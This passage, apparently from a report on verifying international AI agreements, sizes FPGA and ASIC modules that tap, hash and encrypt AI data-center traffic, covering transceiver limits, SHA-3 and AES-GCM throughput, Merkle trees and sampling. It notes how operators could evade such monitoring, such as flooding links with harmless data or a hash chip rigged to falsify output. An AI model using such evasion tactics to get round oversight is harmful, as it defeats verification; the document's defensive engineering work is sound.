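Cankaya and colleagues also leave out incoming prompts, which they consider negligible. They argue that even if prompts contain 20 times as many tokens as answers, the site receives only 20 bytes of prompt for every 200 bytes of packaging it sends around an outgoing token. This assumes one byte per prompt token. At four bytes, the site would receive 80 bytes for every 200 it sends, adding 128 Gb/s of incoming data that the module must also hash.

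The estimate covers text services only, so it omits several kinds of traffic that could be much larger:

- Images, audio and video, in either direction.
- Training data that the site fetches from elsewhere.
- Copies of models. Sending a one-terabyte model to another site in one minute takes 133 Gb/s.
- Training runs that span several sites, which have to keep exchanging gradients, the corrections that each step of training makes to the model.

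Newer accelerators will also raise the rate. NVIDIA advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt for Rubin racks as for the first Blackwell racks. A site that upgraded without increasing its power supply could send up to ten times as much text.

Inspectors should therefore base the module's rate on the capacity of the links at the boundary, since an operator could fill them regardless of the estimated traffic. An agreement could also limit that capacity. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links within each group and an external link fast enough for text but too slow for gradients. Under Cankaya and colleagues' assumptions, 128 accelerators would send about 0.4 Gb/s. The module could very easily handle traffic capped near that level.

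### Why transceivers can run out before logic

Data enters and leaves an FPGA at these speeds through transceivers, hard blocks that each contain one transmitter and one receiver. The manufacturer fixes their number and top speed, and a designer can't build more from lookup tables.

The FPGA that Cankaya and colleagues use as an example could run out of transceivers before it runs out of logic. They estimate that hashing about 410 Gb/s would take only 13 percent of the lookup tables on a mid-range chip from AMD's Kintex UltraScale+ family. According to AMD, chips in this family have at most 32 transceivers that can run at 25 Gb/s or more. A 100-gigabit link normally uses four lanes of 25 Gb/s, so an interlock needs eight transceivers per link, four facing the accelerators and four facing the outside world. Four links would use all 32 transceivers and leave most of the logic unused.

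A tap needs just as many, because it must receive copies of outgoing and incoming traffic on separate sets of receivers. The transmitters beside those receivers mostly go unused.

Current high-end FPGAs have faster transceivers. AMD lists up to 70 at 112 Gb/s for its Versal Premium family, and each can carry one 100 Gb/s Ethernet lane. AMD also lists a peak bandwidth of 9,040 Gb/s, which it describes as both directions combined. That figure is close to the lanes' total in one direction, so counting lanes is safer than relying on it.

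The next table shows how many 100 Gb/s lanes the rates at each attachment point require. The last column shows how many of the best-equipped Versal Premium chips it would take to supply them.

| Attachment point | Lanes | FPGAs with 70 lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of one Rubin | 1,536 | 22 |
| Memory of one H100 | 240 | 4 |
| NVLink of one Rubin | 240 | 4 |
| NVLink of one H100 | 72 | 2 |
| Host link of two Rubins | 144 | 3 |
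| All network traffic of one Rubin | 36 | 1 |
| One 800 Gb/s network card | 16 | 1 |
| Boundary with five 100 Gb/s links | 10 | 1 |

The memory rows are for a tap. An interlock would need twice as many lanes, because reads and writes share the same wires and it would have to handle the full rate on both sides. The rows for memory, NVLink and the newer host links are hypothetical, since an FPGA's transceivers can't simply plug into these connections. Even if they could, a single FPGA wouldn't have enough bandwidth.

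A PCIe slot has a fixed number of lanes. An interlock in the H100's 16-lane slot needs 32 transceivers at 32 Gb/s, 16 on each side. The ConnectX-9 uses the next version of PCIe, which is twice as fast. AMD's second-generation Versal Premium supports that version, and samples were due to reach customers in 2026, according to *AMD Targets High-Bandwidth, High-Performance Workloads with Its Versal Premium Gen. 2 FPGA*.

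A bigger FPGA doesn't always have more fast transceivers. AMD's *Versal Premium VP1902 Adaptive SoC* describes a chip with 8.46 million lookup tables, about 16 times as many as the Kintex chip in the hashing example. But it has only 16 transceivers that run at 112 Gb/s, exactly enough for one 800 Gb/s network card.

Altera's Agilex 7 family has similar limits. Its transceivers sit on separate small chips called F-Tiles, each with up to four fast lanes, according to Intel's *F-Tile Architecture and PMA and FEC Direct PHY IP User Guide*. An Altera development kit has six F-Tiles and therefore at most 24 fast lanes, again enough for one 800 Gb/s card. Some tiles have fast lanes with no outside connection.

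Even an FPGA with enough lanes can be too slow on each one. The ConnectX-9 can run 800 Gb/s Ethernet as eight lanes of 100 Gb/s, which these FPGAs can receive. With InfiniBand, another type of network common in AI clusters, it reaches 800 Gb/s only as four lanes of 200 Gb/s. An FPGA limited to 112 Gb/s per lane would force that link down to 400 Gb/s, unless the module had a separate chip to convert between the lane speeds. Altera has presented a 224 Gb/s transceiver for its next generation of FPGAs, which would be fast enough for the 200 Gb/s lanes.

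The hard Ethernet blocks also support less than 800 Gb/s, with a maximum of 400 Gb/s on the F-Tile and 600 Gb/s on the VP1902. A designer would therefore have to build at least part of an 800 Gb/s port in soft logic.

The data rate at the boundary is much easier to handle. CNX Software's *AMD Versal Prime VM2152 mid-range adaptive SoC features 112 Gbps GTM Transceivers* (2026) describes a mid-range FPGA that already has 112 Gb/s lanes and 600 Gb/s of Ethernet.

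### What happens when the module falls behind

On an optical link, a tap can use a passive splitter, which diverts part of the light and adds practically no delay. The tap's buffer limits how long traffic can arrive faster than the tap can process it. Suppose a tap can process 400 Gb/s and traffic arrives at 800 Gb/s. The surplus builds up at 50 GB/s, so a 16-gigabyte buffer fills in about a third of a second. If each burst is shorter than that, and the link is then quiet for at least as long as the burst lasted, the tap catches up without losing data.

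A tap that can't keep up with even the average data rate has to sample, and it should choose its samples at random. If it drops whatever doesn't fit in the buffer, an operator could flood the link with harmless data when it wants to hide something. A tap that randomly records one message in eight would still miss a single forbidden message seven times out of eight, and random sampling has the same weakness when used for recomputing workloads.

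An interlock that can process only half of a link's data rate slows the link to half speed, and accelerators that need the data sit idle. If the interlock keeps up, the latency it may add depends on where it is placed.

A delay of up to 10 milliseconds at the boundary is reasonable. Cankaya and colleagues use a 10-millisecond buffer in one calculation and consider delays of 10 to 100 milliseconds elsewhere. A language model takes about 30 milliseconds to produce a token, so a customer would hardly notice an extra 10 milliseconds before the first token. If the delay is constant, later tokens still arrive at the same rate.

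Buffering ten milliseconds of traffic in one direction of a 100-gigabit link takes 1,000 megabits of memory, more than the 858 megabits of main on-chip memory in the VP1902. The module therefore needs separate memory chips that are fast enough to write and read the whole stream at the same time.

Between accelerators, the allowed delay is about ten thousand times smaller. A model that runs on several accelerators has to exchange partial results many times for each token, and each exchange must wait for the previous one. Suppose a token takes 30 milliseconds and requires 200 exchanges, each passing through one interlock at the sender and another at the receiver. If the operator accepts a 1 percent slowdown, the 400 crossings can add 0.3 milliseconds in total, or 0.75 microseconds each, which is 300 clock cycles at 400 megahertz. If the token takes 10 milliseconds instead, each crossing can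 add only 100 cycles.

Hashing doesn't have to use up these cycles, because the interlock can forward the data immediately and hash a copy, as a tap would. It only has to hold data back when a rule requires checking the data first, so a designer should keep such rules few and simple on internal links.

### Storing what the module captures

A tap near the chip cannot record all the traffic. Baker and colleagues consider taps at around 1 TB/s on an accelerator's links and around 100 GB/s on a server's network connections. They estimate that each tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in roughly 0.1 to 10 seconds, and conclude that a tap has to sample heavily, process the data as it arrives, or both. The same drive would fill in about 0.05 seconds at the Rubin's memory rate and in 25 seconds at the boundary estimate of 40 GB/s.

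If the module hashes the data, the operator has to store it. Cankaya and colleagues' assumptions imply 1,260 petabytes of outgoing traffic a year. They estimate that the drives would cost about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center.

The hashes can also add up to a high data rate. At 200 million messages per second, one 32-byte hash per message amounts to 51 Gb/s of output, or 200 petabytes a year. If each hash covers 100 messages, the output falls to about 0.5 Gb/s, or 2 petabytes a year. The module can then send its records over a slow transceiver and keep the fast transceivers for traffic. However, an inspector who challenges one hash must then have all 100 messages reproduced.

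### FPGA taps already on the market

Companies already sell FPGA network cards and taps to stock exchanges, trading firms and operators of secure networks. Cankaya and colleagues name the BittWare IA-780i and the Arista 7130 series as examples, and say such products run at full line rate on 10 to 400 Gb/s links with negligible latency. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, has disclosed that it uses dozens of Arista's devices.

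Financial monitoring resembles verification of an AI agreement in that regulators require complete records with precise timestamps, and some traders have a motive to hide what they do. This is good evidence that an FPGA can capture traffic reliably at the speeds expected at a data center's boundary. It is weaker evidence for a verification module, because copying and timestamping packets takes much less logic than hashing every byte. The range also stops at half the speed of a current AI network card.

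Nobody has yet shown the whole gateway working at these speeds. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits per second and say the design still needs testing on real hardware. They cite earlier devices that rewrote packet headers on 100-gigabit links, so the individual steps have precedents.

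## Sizing the hashing

A recorded 256-bit hash commits the operator to one exact string of bits, because finding two strings with the same hash takes about 2^128 attempts.

The commitment covers the packaging of the data as well as its content. An operator who keeps the text of an answer but loses the record of how the server split it into messages can't reproduce the hash. If the data center encrypts its internal links, the module hashes encrypted data, and Cankaya and colleagues propose that the operator store the session keys alongside the plain text. Inspectors can't tell from a hash which computation produced the data, so they still need recomputation.

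### From clock speed to throughput

SHA-3 is the natural choice for fast hardware. The US standards institute NIST published it in 2015, basing it on Keccak, the winner of a public competition. Engineers use both names for the circuits.

SHA-3-256 keeps a 1,600-bit state and reads the message in blocks of 1,088 bits, or 136 bytes. The circuit combines each block with the first 1,088 bits of the state by flipping each state bit where the block has a 1. It then scrambles the whole state in 24 rounds before reading the next block. After the last block, 256 bits of the state are the hash.

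A round mixes each bit with the parity of two nearby columns of bits, rotates the state's 25 words by different amounts, moves the words to new positions, combines each bit with two neighbors, and adds a constant. The rotations and moves need only wires. Each round depends on the result of the previous round, and each block depends on that of the previous block.

Most designs perform one round per clock cycle, so a block takes 24 cycles:

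throughput = 1,088 bits × clock frequency ÷ cycles per block

A core running at 222 MHz therefore hashes 10.1 Gb/s, or about 45 bits per cycle.

This holds only if each block is ready when the core needs it. Ewert, Poudel and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Unified SHA-3/SHAKE Architecture with a Fault-Resilient State*, built a compact core that takes in one byte per cycle. Loading a block takes 168 cycles and the rounds take another 24. Their 45-nanometer ASIC version runs at 714 MHz. The formula gives 32 Gb/s if only the 24 cycles are counted, but including loading reduces the throughput to about 4 Gb/s. A module therefore needs an input much wider than one byte.

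Published speeds also depend on the version of SHA-3. Many papers report the 512-bit version, which takes in only 576 bits per block. Multiplying its throughput by 1.89 gives the throughput of SHA-3-256 on the same core.

The older and more widely used SHA-256 produces a hash of the same length but is much slower in hardware. Its blocks are 512 bits long and go through 64 rounds, so a core that performs one round per cycle processes only 8 bits per cycle. The rounds also contain chains of 32-bit additions, which limit the clock speed. The University of Electro-Communications' *SHA-3 FPGA Implementation*, a set of results from the years of the SHA-3 competition, includes a SHA-256 core on a Virtex-5 FPGA that ran at 260 MHz, took 68 cycles per block and reached 1.96 Gb/s. With the interface counted, a block took 148 cycles and throughput fell to 0.9 Gb/s.

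An ASIC doesn't fully make up for this. Nannipieri et al., in *SHA2 and SHA-3 Accelerator Design in a 7nm Technology*, estimate that a 14-nanometer SHA-256 circuit running at 1.53 GHz has a throughput of 6.2 Gb/s, assuming 256 bits of input per block. With the full 512 bits and 67 cycles per block, it would be 11.7 Gb/s, about the same as a 222 MHz SHA-3 core on an FPGA.

### One long stream or many short ones

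A single long message is serial work, so extra cores don't speed it up and the delay gap applies in full.

A designer can try to gain speed by unrolling, which means building several rounds in a row and running them all in one longer clock cycle, but the gain is small for the area it adds. In ASIC figures quoted by Nannipieri and colleagues, going from one round per cycle to six raised throughput from 22.4 to 34.6 Gb/s, while the area tripled from 48,000 to 145,000 gates and the clock slowed from 526 to 135 MHz. Ewert and colleagues also unrolled their core, and their ASIC clock speeds imply 73 Gb/s with four rounds per cycle and 79 Gb/s with all 24, at five times the area. These two throughputs leave out the time to load data.

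Pipelining works better for many messages. The designer puts registers between or within the rounds, so several messages can be in progress at once, each at a different stage. This raises total throughput but does not speed up any one message. Nannipieri and colleagues decided against it because they expected their engine to handle one request at a time.

The published throughput of a pipelined core is normally the total for all the messages it processes at once. George Mason University's *Details of Result ID 1858* lists the number of message streams, which is two for its pipelined Keccak core. Many papers leave out the number of streams, so a buyer should ask for it.

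Network traffic is easy to divide among cores if the module hashes it in separate units. Suppose a 100 Gb/s link carries units of 20,000 bytes. A new unit arrives every 1.6 microseconds, and a 10 Gb/s core takes 16 microseconds to hash it. Ten cores taking turns can keep up if they have a buffer of roughly 200 kilobytes for the units in progress. An FPGA has that much on-chip memory.

### Checking the 34 Gb/s estimate

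The earlier estimate that hashing about 410 Gb/s takes 13 percent of a mid-range FPGA depends on the speed of a single core. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a SHA-3-256 core on a Virtex-7, an older AMD FPGA, reaches 34 Gb/s in 1,375 slices. Each slice on that chip holds four LUTs, so a core uses 5,500 LUTs. Twelve cores need 66,000 of the 522,720 LUTs on the Kintex KU15P.

They cite no source for the core, and the speed is too high for the simplest design. At one round per cycle, 34 Gb/s requires a 750 MHz clock, slightly faster than the 714 MHz that Ewert and colleagues reached on an ASIC. Ewert and colleagues compare other cores, including one that runs at 228 MHz on a Virtex-7 and one at 222 MHz on the related Artix-7. *A Novel Hardware Architecture for Enhancing the Keccak Hash Function* (2023) reviews several faster designs, of which the fastest ran at 415 MHz on a Virtex-7 and 424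 MHz on a Virtex-6. The 424 MHz core hashes 19.2 Gb/s.

The core most likely contains two rounds with a register between them and works on two messages at once. It would then finish two blocks every 24 cycles and need a clock of only 375 MHz. The area is also consistent with this design, since the two-round version of the core by Ewert and colleagues takes 5,694 LUTs. *A Novel Hardware Architecture* combines unrolling and pipelining in roughly this way and reports up to 33.1 Gb/s on a Virtex-6 and 38.0 Gb/s on a Virtex-7.

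If this is right, 34 Gb/s is achievable for many separate messages, but a single stream would get only 17 Gb/s. A data center's boundary carries many messages, so the 34 Gb/s estimate is reasonable there.

It is still optimistic for planning. Researchers usually measure a single core on an otherwise empty chip, where the software can place everything close together. In a module, dozens of cores share the wiring with the network ports and buffers, so the clock will probably be slower.

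The 222 MHz core on the Artix-7 is a more cautious choice. It takes 3,953 LUTs in 1,036 slices, and the slice count indicates that the design software had fitted the core to a real chip. This rounds to 10 Gb/s in 4,000 LUTs. The KU15P is newer and faster, so a good design should do better on it.

The area is less uncertain than the speed. *Scabbard* (2024), a paper on encryption hardware, used the Keccak designers' high-speed core, which took about 5,900 LUTs, including the circuit that feeds it data.

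### Cores and lookup tables at four data rates

The table applies both sets of assumptions to data rates from the previous section. It assumes long messages and counts only the hash cores.

| Data to hash | Cores at 34 Gb/s | LUTs | Share of a KU15P | Cores at 10 Gb/s | LUTs | Share of a KU15P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 Gb/s (boundary estimate) | 10 | 55,000 | 11% | 32 | 128,000 | 24% |
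| 800 Gb/s (one network card, one direction) | 24 | 132,000 | 25% | 80 | 320,000 | 61% |
| 7.2 Tb/s (NVLink of one H100) | 212 | 1.17 million | 2.2 chips | 720 | 2.88 million | 5.5 chips |
| 24 Tb/s (NVLink of one Rubin, current specification) | 706 | 3.88 million | 7.4 chips | 2,400 | 9.6 million | 18 chips |

At the boundary, the hashing fits on one mid-range FPGA under either assumption. For an 800 Gb/s network card, hashing both directions with the slower cores would take 640,000 LUTs, more than the KU15P has, so the designer would need a larger chip or a better core.

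Hashing at the NVLink rates would take several mid-range FPGAs per accelerator. The Rubin row uses NVIDIA's current figure of 3 TB/s. At the 3.6 TB/s listed in January 2026, or 28.8 Tb/s, the hashing would take 848 of the faster cores, filling about 9 chips, or 2,880 of the slower ones, filling about 22. The very large VP1902 could hold the slower cores for one H100 in about a third of its 8.46 million LUTs, but its 16 fast transceivers couldn't bring in the data fast enough.

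### The penalty for small messages

A hash core always processes whole blocks. SHA3-256 also marks the end of each message with padding, which takes at least one byte when the message is a whole number of bytes long. A 135-byte message therefore fits in one 136-byte block, but a 136-byte message needs two.

The 200-byte messages in the boundary estimate also need two blocks each, or 272 bytes. At 200 million messages per second, the cores must process 435 Gb/s of blocks to hash 320 Gb/s of data. The twelve cores that Cankaya and colleagues propose can process 408 Gb/s of blocks, so they could hash only 300 Gb/s of such messages. Adding a thirteenth core would let them keep up. A design with 10 Gb/s cores would need 44 of them instead of 32, and the 44 would take up about a third of the KU15P.

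Hashing several messages together removes most of the penalty. Joining a hundred 200-byte messages end to end fills 148 blocks instead of 200 and cuts the load from 435 to 322 Gb/s. Joining a thousand would save less than 1 percent more.

Packet headers don't add to the load, because the gateway hashes only the contents of packets.

### The gap between FPGA and ASIC versions of the same hash

Few publications describe one SHA-3 design on both an FPGA and an ASIC, and collections from the competition years rarely help. TU Graz's *SHA-3 Hardware Implementations*, for example, lists ASIC results separately, including a Keccak core with 48,000 gates on a 130-nanometer process. The ratio of an ASIC entry to an FPGA entry would reflect differences between the designs as well as between the chips.

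The most useful comparison is between the 222 MHz Artix-7 core and an ASIC version by the same designers. The ASIC reached 1,316 MHz in 45-nanometer standard cells, according to the comparison by Ewert and colleagues, or 5.9 times the FPGA's clock speed. With circuits added to detect faults, the FPGA ran at 111 MHz and the ASIC at 719 MHz, a ratio of 6.5. Kuon and Rose's general delay gap is 3.4 to 4.6, so hashing seems to suit FPGAs somewhat worse than the average circuit does.

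One plausible reason is the wiring. The steps that rotate and move words use almost no resources on an ASIC, but on an FPGA all 1,600 bits must pass through programmable switches in every round.

The Artix-7 uses a newer process than the ASIC, so the ASIC's speed advantage would be larger if both used the same process. But the Artix-7 belongs to AMD's low-cost range, and a faster FPGA would narrow the gap. The ASIC figure also relies on FreePDK45, a process model made for teaching and research, and may omit some of the delay that real wiring would add. A sensible planning figure is that an ASIC hashes a single stream 5 or 6 times as fast as an FPGA. An ASIC core at 1,316 MHz would hash one stream at about 60 Gb/s, compared with 10 Gb/s for the FPGA version.

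Two other pairs do not measure the speed gap between FPGAs and ASICs, although their ratios are much larger. The core by Ewert and colleagues runs at 714 MHz on the ASIC and 20 MHz on the FPGA, a ratio of 36, but 20 MHz is the clock of the small processor they attached it to. Nannipieri and colleagues ran their SHA-3 core at 110 MHz on a Stratix IV and report over 230 Gb/s for the 7-nanometer ASIC version, which implies a clock of nearly 5 GHz and a ratio of about 44. They used the FPGA only to check that the design worked and did not try to optimize it. The FPGA was also several process generations older, and the ASIC speed is an estimate from design software.

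None of these pairs gives the area of both versions in square millimeters, so Kuon and Rose's ratio of 35 for soft logic is still the best available assumption for area.

### A packet authenticator at 100 Gb/s

An FPGA has already hashed part of every packet on a 100-gigabit link. *LIHA* (Dehghanchaleshtori, Dalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stops senders from faking their network address. The sender's network card computes a SHA-256 hash of selected header fields and a secret key, and attaches the hash to the packet. The receiver, which has the same key, repeats the calculation and drops the packet if the result differs.

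The design ran at 250 MHz on an Alveo U200, a card with an AMD UltraScale+ FPGA. Each of the 64 hash rounds takes one cycle, and the pipeline works on many packets at once. Looking up the key, hashing and handling the packet added an average of 125 cycles, or half a microsecond. Round trips between two servers took 2 to 4 microseconds longer.

The system reached 100 Gb/s when programs sent packets directly to the card. A single thread using the normal Linux network software reached only 14 to 15 Gb/s because the server's processor was too slow. A version of LiHA that hashed in software needed about 1.3 microseconds of processor time per hash. At that speed, hashing the boundary's 200 million messages per second would occupy 260 processor threads.

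LiHA's delay of 0.5 microseconds is within the 0.75 microseconds allowed for an interlock between accelerators when a token takes 30 milliseconds. When a token takes 10 milliseconds, the limit is 0.25 microseconds, so the interlock would have to hash a copy of the data.

LiHA is much easier to build than a verification module because it hashes no packet contents, so its work per packet is the same whether the packet holds 100 bytes or 1,500. A 64-byte key fills a SHA-256 block, so the header fields and padding should require a second one. Two blocks take 128 rounds, which don't fit into 125 cycles, so the FPGA version presumably hashes a shorter input than the description suggests.

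The same kind of pipeline could in principle hash packet contents. If it accepts a new block every cycle, it can process 250 million blocks per second, or 128 Gb/s. A 100-gigabit link carries about 8 million full 1,500-byte packets per second, and each packet needs 24 blocks, so the pipeline would have to process about 200 million blocks per second. However, each block of a packet has to wait for the previous one to pass through all 64 stages, which limits a single packet to 2 Gb/s. To keep up with the link, the module would have to process about 50 packets at once.

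### Choosing the hashing unit

The hashing unit is the amount of traffic that one hash covers. Larger units leave fewer hashes to store but make each check require more recomputation. Cankaya and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the module produces one hash per month, and checking it means recomputing a month of work.

Hashed units don't have to line up with customers' requests. In one example, a unit covers 150 packets of one token each, and two answers have 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. To reproduce it, the operator has to supply both prompts and know exactly where the unit ended.

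The unit must also be large enough that inspectors can't guess its contents. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip as fast as a Bitcoin miner could try 5.2 × 10^20 messages in a month. If only about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position, that is enough tries to guess nearly seven tokens. A unit of 100 packets is far too large to guess this way, and large enough to remove most of the small-message penalty.

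### Tree hashing

The module can still use many cores on a long stream that needs a single hash if it arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree. It splits the stream into chunks and hashes each one separately. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any bit of the stream changes the root.

A hash tree adds little work if the chunks are large. An 8,192-byte chunk fills 61 blocks of SHA-3-256. A pair of hashes is 64 bytes long and fits in one block, and a tree has about as many pairs as chunks, so the tree adds about one block for every 61, or less than 2 percent. With 200-byte chunks, it would add about one block for every two. The designer can reduce this overhead by joining four hashes at a time, since four also fit in one block.

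A tree also lets inspectors check one chunk without needing all the data, as they would with an ordinary hash. For a tree with about a million chunks, or 8.6 gigabytes of data, the operator supplies the chunk and the 20 neighboring hashes along the path to the root, which total 640 bytes. The inspectors recompute the path and compare the result with the root they already hold.

The chunks must still be long enough to resist guessing, because the operator reveals some of their hashes during a check. The rules should also require the module to mark chunks and pairs of hashes differently before hashing them, so that an operator cannot present a pair as a chunk. NIST's 2016 standard for parallel hashing, ParallelHash, uses only two levels, so checking one chunk would require the hashes of all the others.

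### When hashing still falls behind

Tree hashing removes the speed limit on a single stream without weakening the evidence, but it doesn't reduce the total work. If the FPGA can't fit enough cores, the designer needs another solution.

Hashing the data in larger units reduces the load if the traffic consists of small messages, by about a quarter in the boundary example. The inspectors can then no longer check one message without the rest of its unit. Arranging the messages in a tree would restore this ability but require more hashing.

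Hashing only a random sample of units can cut the load as far as necessary, with little loss of detection when cheating is widespread. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 randomly chosen records has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. If the module hashes only a quarter of the units, about one in a thousand of the hashed units is still false, so checking 3,200 of them gives the same chance of detection. But a single forbidden message has a 75 percent chance of not being hashed, and later checks cannot detect it if so.

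The remaining option is to add a fixed hash chip and keep the FPGA for everything else. Nannipieri and colleagues estimate that four of their 7-nanometer cores, with roughly 30,000 gates each, could hash 800 Gb/s. If the cores ran at half that speed, eight would be needed, and the chip would still be tiny. *High-performance FPGA implementation of the secure hash algorithm 3* reports a design with six pipeline stages that reaches 115 Gb/s for the 512-bit version on a Virtex-6. That would need a clock of about 800 MHz if each stage performs one round per cycle, so a designer shouldn't count on it to replace the hash chip without seeing how the core works.

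With a fixed chip, inspectors can no longer read the hashing circuit from a configuration file. They can test the chip with known data, but a saboteur could have designed it to output the hash of some harmless file when it receives a certain pattern. The FPGA can guard against this by rehashing a random sample of the real traffic and comparing the results. One 10 Gb/s core could recheck about 1 percent of the units on an 800 Gb/s link. This would soon expose a chip that often falsifies hashes, but it would miss a single false hash about 99 times out of 100.

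## Encrypting accelerator links

A hash lets an inspector check what a module recorded months earlier, but it doesn't protect data traveling between modules. Someone with access to the cable could copy the traffic, alter it, or connect an undeclared accelerator. An interlock can guard against this by encrypting everything it sends and adding a tag to each packet. The tag lets the receiver confirm that the packet came from an approved module and hasn't changed.

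Whoever controls the keys also controls which accelerators can work together. Petrie and Aarne propose a protocol in which the operator first declares which accelerators will send data to which. Each module gets the public keys of its approved partners from a local table or from an outside body that grants permission. The module then picks a random session key for its outgoing traffic and sends it to each partner, encrypted so that only that partner can read it, so an undeclared accelerator never receives a key.

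Each module uses the same session key for all its partners, because AI workloads often send the same data to many accelerators. But an attacker who breaks into one module gets the keys of every module that sends to it and can impersonate those modules. Petrie and Aarne suggest limiting this risk by having senders occasionally sign a hash of their past traffic with their private keys. Network switches that do calculations on passing data would need modules too, since they have to decrypt the data first.

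The tag can't replace the hash. The sender and the receiver both hold the session key, and anyone with that key can construct a different message with the same tag. The receiver can therefore use the tag to authenticate a message, but an inspector can't later use it to prove which message was sent.

An interlock that does its own encryption can hash the data first, so the operator doesn't have to store session keys for inspections. This doesn't work if the accelerators have already encrypted the data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes Blackwell accelerators that encrypt their own NVLink traffic, so an interlock outside the chip couldn't read the data without NVIDIA's session keys.

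### How AES-GCM works

Petrie and Aarne propose AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts and authenticates data together. It is built on AES, which uses a secret key to scramble each 16-byte block in 10 rounds for a 128-bit key or 14 for a 256-bit key.

The sender uses AES to encrypt a series of counter blocks rather than the data itself. Each block contains a nonce, a number used for only one message, and a counter that goes up by one from block to block. The encrypted blocks form a keystream, and the sender flips each bit of the data where the keystream has a 1. The receiver generates the same keystream and flips the bits back. Each block can be encrypted independently, so many AES circuits can work at once, and they can start before the data arrives.

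A nonce must never repeat under the same key, because an attacker could then forge tags. A module that loses its counter in a power cut should therefore choose a new session key when it restarts.

To compute the tag, the sender combines each encrypted block X with a running value Y and multiplies the result by a secret number H:

Y₁ = X₁ · H, and then Yᵢ = (Yᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Xᵢ) · H

The symbol ⊕ again means flipping bits, and the multiplication follows special rules for 128-bit numbers. After the last block, the sender masks Y with one more encrypted counter block.

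This looks as serial as a SHA-3 hash, but the formula can be multiplied out. For four blocks it becomes:

Y₄ = X₁·H⁴ ⊕ X₂·H³ ⊕ X₃·H² ⊕ X₄·H

One multiplier can now handle blocks 1 and 3 while another handles blocks 2 and 4. *A High-Throughput AES-GCM Implementation on GPUs* (Lemes-Perera, Alarcon and colleagues, 2026) splits the work among many GPU threads this way. *Fast Low Level Disk Encryption Using FPGAs* (2024) describes a similar calculation on an FPGA, with two multipliers that keep pace with two AES pipelines. Each multiplier has four pipeline stages, so the design keeps eight separate partial results in progress.

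Replicating the round hardware lets AES-GCM process a single stream as fast as the available area allows, but a single SHA-3 stream is limited to the speed of one core unless the designer switches to tree hashing.

Encryption adds little latency. In *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), a network card design for FPGAs, the AES circuit takes 10 clock cycles, or 25 nanoseconds. The receiver should also hold each packet until it has checked the tag. A 4,096-byte packet takes 41 nanoseconds to arrive at 800 Gb/s, so both delays fit within even the stricter limit of 0.25 microseconds per crossing. The 16-byte tag adds 0.4 percent to that packet, but 8 percent to a 200-byte message.

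### Checking the flexHEG estimate

Petrie and Aarne estimate the share of an H100's arithmetic needed to encrypt its traffic. They count 14 rounds of about four operations each, or roughly 50 operations per byte, and add about 25 for the tag, for a total of 75. The H100 can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit integers.

- NVLink: 900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) = 3.4%, which they give as 3%
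- Memory: 3,000 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) = 11%
- Host bus: 128 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) = 0.5%

The printed formula for the host bus mistakenly uses the memory's bandwidth of 3,000 GB/s, which would give 11 percent again. The stated result of 0.5 percent is correct for the bus's 128 GB/s.

An accelerator would need more than 3 percent of its arithmetic to encrypt its NVLink traffic. Lemes-Perera and colleagues measured 541 Gb/s (68 GB/s) on an H100 for the tag calculation alone. At that speed, it would take more than 13 H100s to compute the tags for one H100's NVLink traffic. By Petrie and Aarne's count of 25 operations per byte for the tag, the chip should have been over a thousand times faster. The measured H100 was the slower PCIe version, and better software might help, but neither is likely to explain such a large difference.

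The main reason is that nearly all of an H100's 8-bit arithmetic comes from units built to multiply matrices. *AES-GX* (Camilo, Aqdas and colleagues, 2026) points out that AES consists of table lookups, byte shuffles and bit flips, and that GPUs have no dedicated instruction for it.

For the same reason, these percentages can't be converted into FPGA area. A byte shuffle counts as an operation on a processor but needs only wires on an FPGA, while the multiplication for the tag takes thousands of lookup tables. A designer has to estimate area from FPGA implementations instead.

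### AES-GCM in soft logic

*Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an AES core that AI agents designed for both an FPGA and a 7-nanometer ASIC. Both versions accept 16 bytes per cycle, so the FPGA version reaches 128 Gb/s at 1 GHz and the ASIC version reaches 410 Gb/s at 3.2 GHz. The ASIC version is 3.2 times as fast, which is close to the general delay gap between FPGAs and ASICs, although the FPGA uses an older process and the ASIC exists only as a layout.

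The agents also chose different FPGA and ASIC circuits for the S-box, the table that AES uses to replace one byte with another. On the FPGA, each S-box takes 32 LUTs. A 128-bit key requires 160 S-boxes, or 5,120 LUTs, and a 256-bit key would require 224, or 7,168 LUTs. The ASIC version spreads each S-box over several pipeline stages, and the whole core occupies 0.11 square millimeters.

This core produces no tag, and 1 GHz is far too optimistic for a crowded FPGA. The AES circuit in *RoCE BALBOA* is a more realistic example because it runs on a working 100 Gb/s link. It takes 65,662 LUTs, or 5 percent of the FPGA. A server processor with 16 cores reached only about 29 Gb/s on the same task. But this circuit also produces no tag, and it encrypts each block separately without a counter. A module shouldn't use that mode, because identical input blocks produce identical encrypted blocks.

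Commercial designs include the tag. Altera lists a core, the XIP1113H, that takes 23,773 adaptive logic modules (ALMs), Altera's counterpart to LUTs, on a Cyclone 10 GX. The same core reaches 51 Gb/s on an AMD chip, or 16 bytes per cycle at about 400 MHz. A larger core for link encryption, the XIP1213E, takes 218,238 ALMs on an Agilex chip and reaches 133 Gb/s on an AMD chip. It needs 3.5 times as much logic per Gb/s, perhaps because it also handles packet formats or because the area figure is for a faster version. Since the area and speed figures for both cores come from different chips, they can only give a range for the amount of logic likely to be needed.

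If one ALM counts as one LUT, the smaller core needs about 460 LUTs per Gb/s. The cautious estimate for SHA-3 was 400, so a module that both encrypts and hashes in soft logic needs roughly twice the area of one that only hashes.

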